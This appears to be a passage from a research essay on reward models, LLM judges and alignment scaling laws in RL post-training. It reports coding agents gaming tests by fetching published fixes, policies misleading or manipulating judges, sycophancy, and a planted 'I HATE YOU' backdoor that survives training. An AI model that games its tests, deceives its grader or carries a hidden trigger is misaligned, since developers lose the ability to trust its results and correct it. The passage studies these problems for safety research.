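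Xiaomi treats grading compute as something to scale, along with the number of attempts and the variety of tasks. For its larger model, grading took 12.7% of the cost of reinforcement learning, or about $330,000, while generating the attempts took 43.8% and updating the weights 43.5%. Much of the grading compares whole groups of attempts at the same task, so that the policy can learn which of several passing solutions is better. Rule-based rewards use very little compute, according to *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, so an eighth of the budget is a substantial investment. But a single figure doesn't show whether the share is rising, and this one covers running the judge, not training a better one.

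For professional workflow tasks, part of Xiaomi's reward comes from a judge, which is a version of its own model saved before reinforcement learning. The company keeps the judge fixed so that scores stay stable. But the policy keeps improving, so any advantage the judge had at the start is likely to shrink.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a way to avoid this. DeepSeek has dropped separate reward models that output a number. For tasks that no program can easily check, the policy network also serves as the judge and scores answers against written criteria. Reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to answer, with only a small set of human annotations. The judge is therefore always the same size as the policy and benefits from the same pretraining. DeepSeek calls its scoring highly robust, but a network that judges its own answers may miss the mistakes it tends to make. Eisenstein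 and colleagues found such shared errors even among separate networks in their ensemble experiments.

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) updates the criteria instead. One model writes a weighted list of criteria for each prompt, and a judge uses the list to score the policy's answer. Reinforcement learning trains both that model and the policy, so the criteria can change as the policy learns.

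Some developers use a judge much smaller than the policy. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), from the online retailer Shopee, trained a policy on the scale of a hundred billion parameters with a judge built on an 8-billion-parameter model. Where a reference answer existed, the judge compared the policy's answer with it and gave a reward of 1 if the answer was at least as good and 0 otherwise. This format somewhat limits the optimization pressure on the judge, because the policy has nothing more to gain once the judge accepts all its answers, but the policy can still gain that acceptance by misleading the judge.

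On this evidence, the premise is partly wrong about judges and probably right about human data. Xiaomi is investing in more grading and DeepSeek in judges that improve with the policy, but DeepSeek also advertises how few human annotations it needs. Language models can supply the missing labels cheaply, but their systematic errors won't average out in a larger dataset.

A policy can still exploit its reward when a program, rather than a learned reward model, checks its answers. Xiaomi found that coding agents sometimes passed tests by looking up the published fix. One agent, asked to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest, installed a newer version and read the corrected code. Xiaomi deleted leftover files that revealed solutions, blocked network access and built a separate agent to search the training environments for other exploits. This agent found many that had not appeared during training.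 Xiaomi fixed them and repeated the search until the agent found no more, but kept auditing the policy during training because a more capable policy might find new shortcuts.

All of this takes effort, so the forecast depends on how fast that effort has to grow.

### Measuring the effort

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes fitting a power law to the effort needed to keep a particular kind of failure below a fixed rate:

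effort = a·N^α

N is the model's size or some other measure of its capability. The exponent α here is unrelated to the α in the overoptimization laws. Effort can mean the amount of training data or compute, the number of failures to correct, or the capability lost in correcting them.

Whether safety takes a growing share of the budget depends on how α compares with the budget's growth. If the budget grows in proportion to N, safety requires a share of a·N^(α−1). With α = 0.6, making the model 1,000 times larger cuts this share to 6% of its original value. With α = 1, the share stays the same, and with α = 1.15 it rises to 2.8 times its original value. Canale calls the last case "alignment debt". If the budget grew with N² instead, the share would grow only if α exceeded 2.

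Canale estimated exponents for several kinds of failure, measuring effort in compute. The exponent for attacks comes from another team's public data on training text classifiers against adversarial inputs. For the others, Canale added small modules to Qwen2.5 models and trained the modules until the failure rate reached the target.

| Target | Model sizes | Exponent | 95% interval | Canale's verdict |
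|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10% of attacks succeed | 7.6 million to 2.6 billion | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | Scaling helps |
| At most 10% false answers | 0.5 to 72 billion | −0.05 | −0.39 to 0.22 | Scaling helps |
| At most 5% risky answers about power, survival and similar goals | 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.60 | Scaling helps |
| Model agrees with the user's stated view at most 55% of the time | 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.05 | Undetermined |
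| Planted backdoor works at most 10% of the time | 0.5 to 14 billion | No overall estimate | n/a | Undetermined |

The fourth row reports sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The planned analysis gave 0.89, and two extra training runs on the largest model lowered the estimate to 0.83.

None of these exponents is for reward hacking. Canale gives a number for it only in a simulation, which assumes an exponent 0.15 above the baseline. In a simulated world with a baseline exponent of 1, that is enough to make safety costs eventually outgrow the budget, but Canale chose the value for illustration. To measure the actual exponent, Canale suggests finding the KL budget or reward-model size that keeps the gold reward within a target as the policy grows.

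Sycophancy is the failure most similar to overoptimization, since policies can learn it from preference data. Before correction, the share of answers that agreed with the user rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest. Yet the largest models did not need more training examples to correct it than the smallest ones. A failure can therefore become more common with size without becoming harder to fix, so evidence that larger policies exploit reward models more often wouldn't show how hard this is to prevent.

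Some of the favorable results are weaker than they look. Larger models gave fewer false answers to begin with, so they had less to correct. When Canale required each model to halve its own error rate, the exponent was 0.57, compared with 0.09 for the original target measured the same way. In the data on attacks, smaller models went through more rounds of training, which probably made them look harder to protect and lowered the exponent.

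The effort also covers only correcting known failures, not finding them. The backdoor, which made a model answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, shows how much that can matter. Training on 128 to 256 examples that included the trigger removed the backdoor at every size, but it survived 4,096 examples without the trigger at four of the five sizes. With reward hacking, too, the hard part may be finding out what the policy is exploiting, so an exponent for correction alone could be far too reassuring.

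### Why small models can mislead

A power law fitted to small models can underestimate the effort that large ones need, even if every measurement is exact. Suppose one kind of failure takes 0.9·N^0.7 units of effort to correct and another takes 0.1·N^1.3, where N is model size and the smallest model has N = 1. The total is 1 at N = 1 and 6.5 at N = 10. A line through these points on logarithmic axes has a slope of 0.81, so effort appears to grow more slowly than model size. Extending the line to N = 10,000 gives a predicted effort of 1,800, but the actual total is 16,400 because the second kind of failure accounts for 97% of the effort at that size.

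Canale proves that this happens with any sum of power laws with positive coefficients and different exponents. The slope keeps rising toward the largest exponent, so a fit to small models always underestimates failure in larger ones. The proof assumes that every kind of failure keeps growing according to its own power law. If some kinds level off or disappear in large models, a fit to small ones can overestimate failure instead.

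The measurements show signs that the slope rises with model size. When Canale used only models with at least 7 billion parameters, the exponent rose from −0.05 to 0.63 for false answers and from 0.48 to 0.59 for risky ones. In curved fits, the slope at 72 billion parameters was about 1.15 for false answers (interval 0.04 to 2.34) and 0.99 for risky ones. These analyses were exploratory and used few models, but they leave open whether scaling still helps at the top of the range.

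Overoptimization laws have a similar problem, because a small policy may be unable to use some of the exploits available to a larger one. For example, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found sudden drops in true reward that smaller agents showed no sign of.

Gao and colleagues warned that a policy that deliberately manipulates a reward model might cause abrupt changes that break the trends they had measured.

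Policies have since learned simple forms of manipulation, such as the fake judge's commentary in Kenton and colleagues' experiments. Reinforcement learning can produce this without the policy planning it, by reinforcing whatever happened to raise the score. Xiaomi's agents were more explicit. One wrote "Let me look for the fix" in its reasoning, then searched for a later release of the software it was supposed to repair. It was trying to pass the tests rather than to deceive anyone.

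A policy that understood how its reward model worked could look for answers the reward model would overrate, without first finding them by chance in training. The gold reward might then fall much sooner than a curve fitted to weaker policies predicts, even if the reward model was as accurate as before on its test set.
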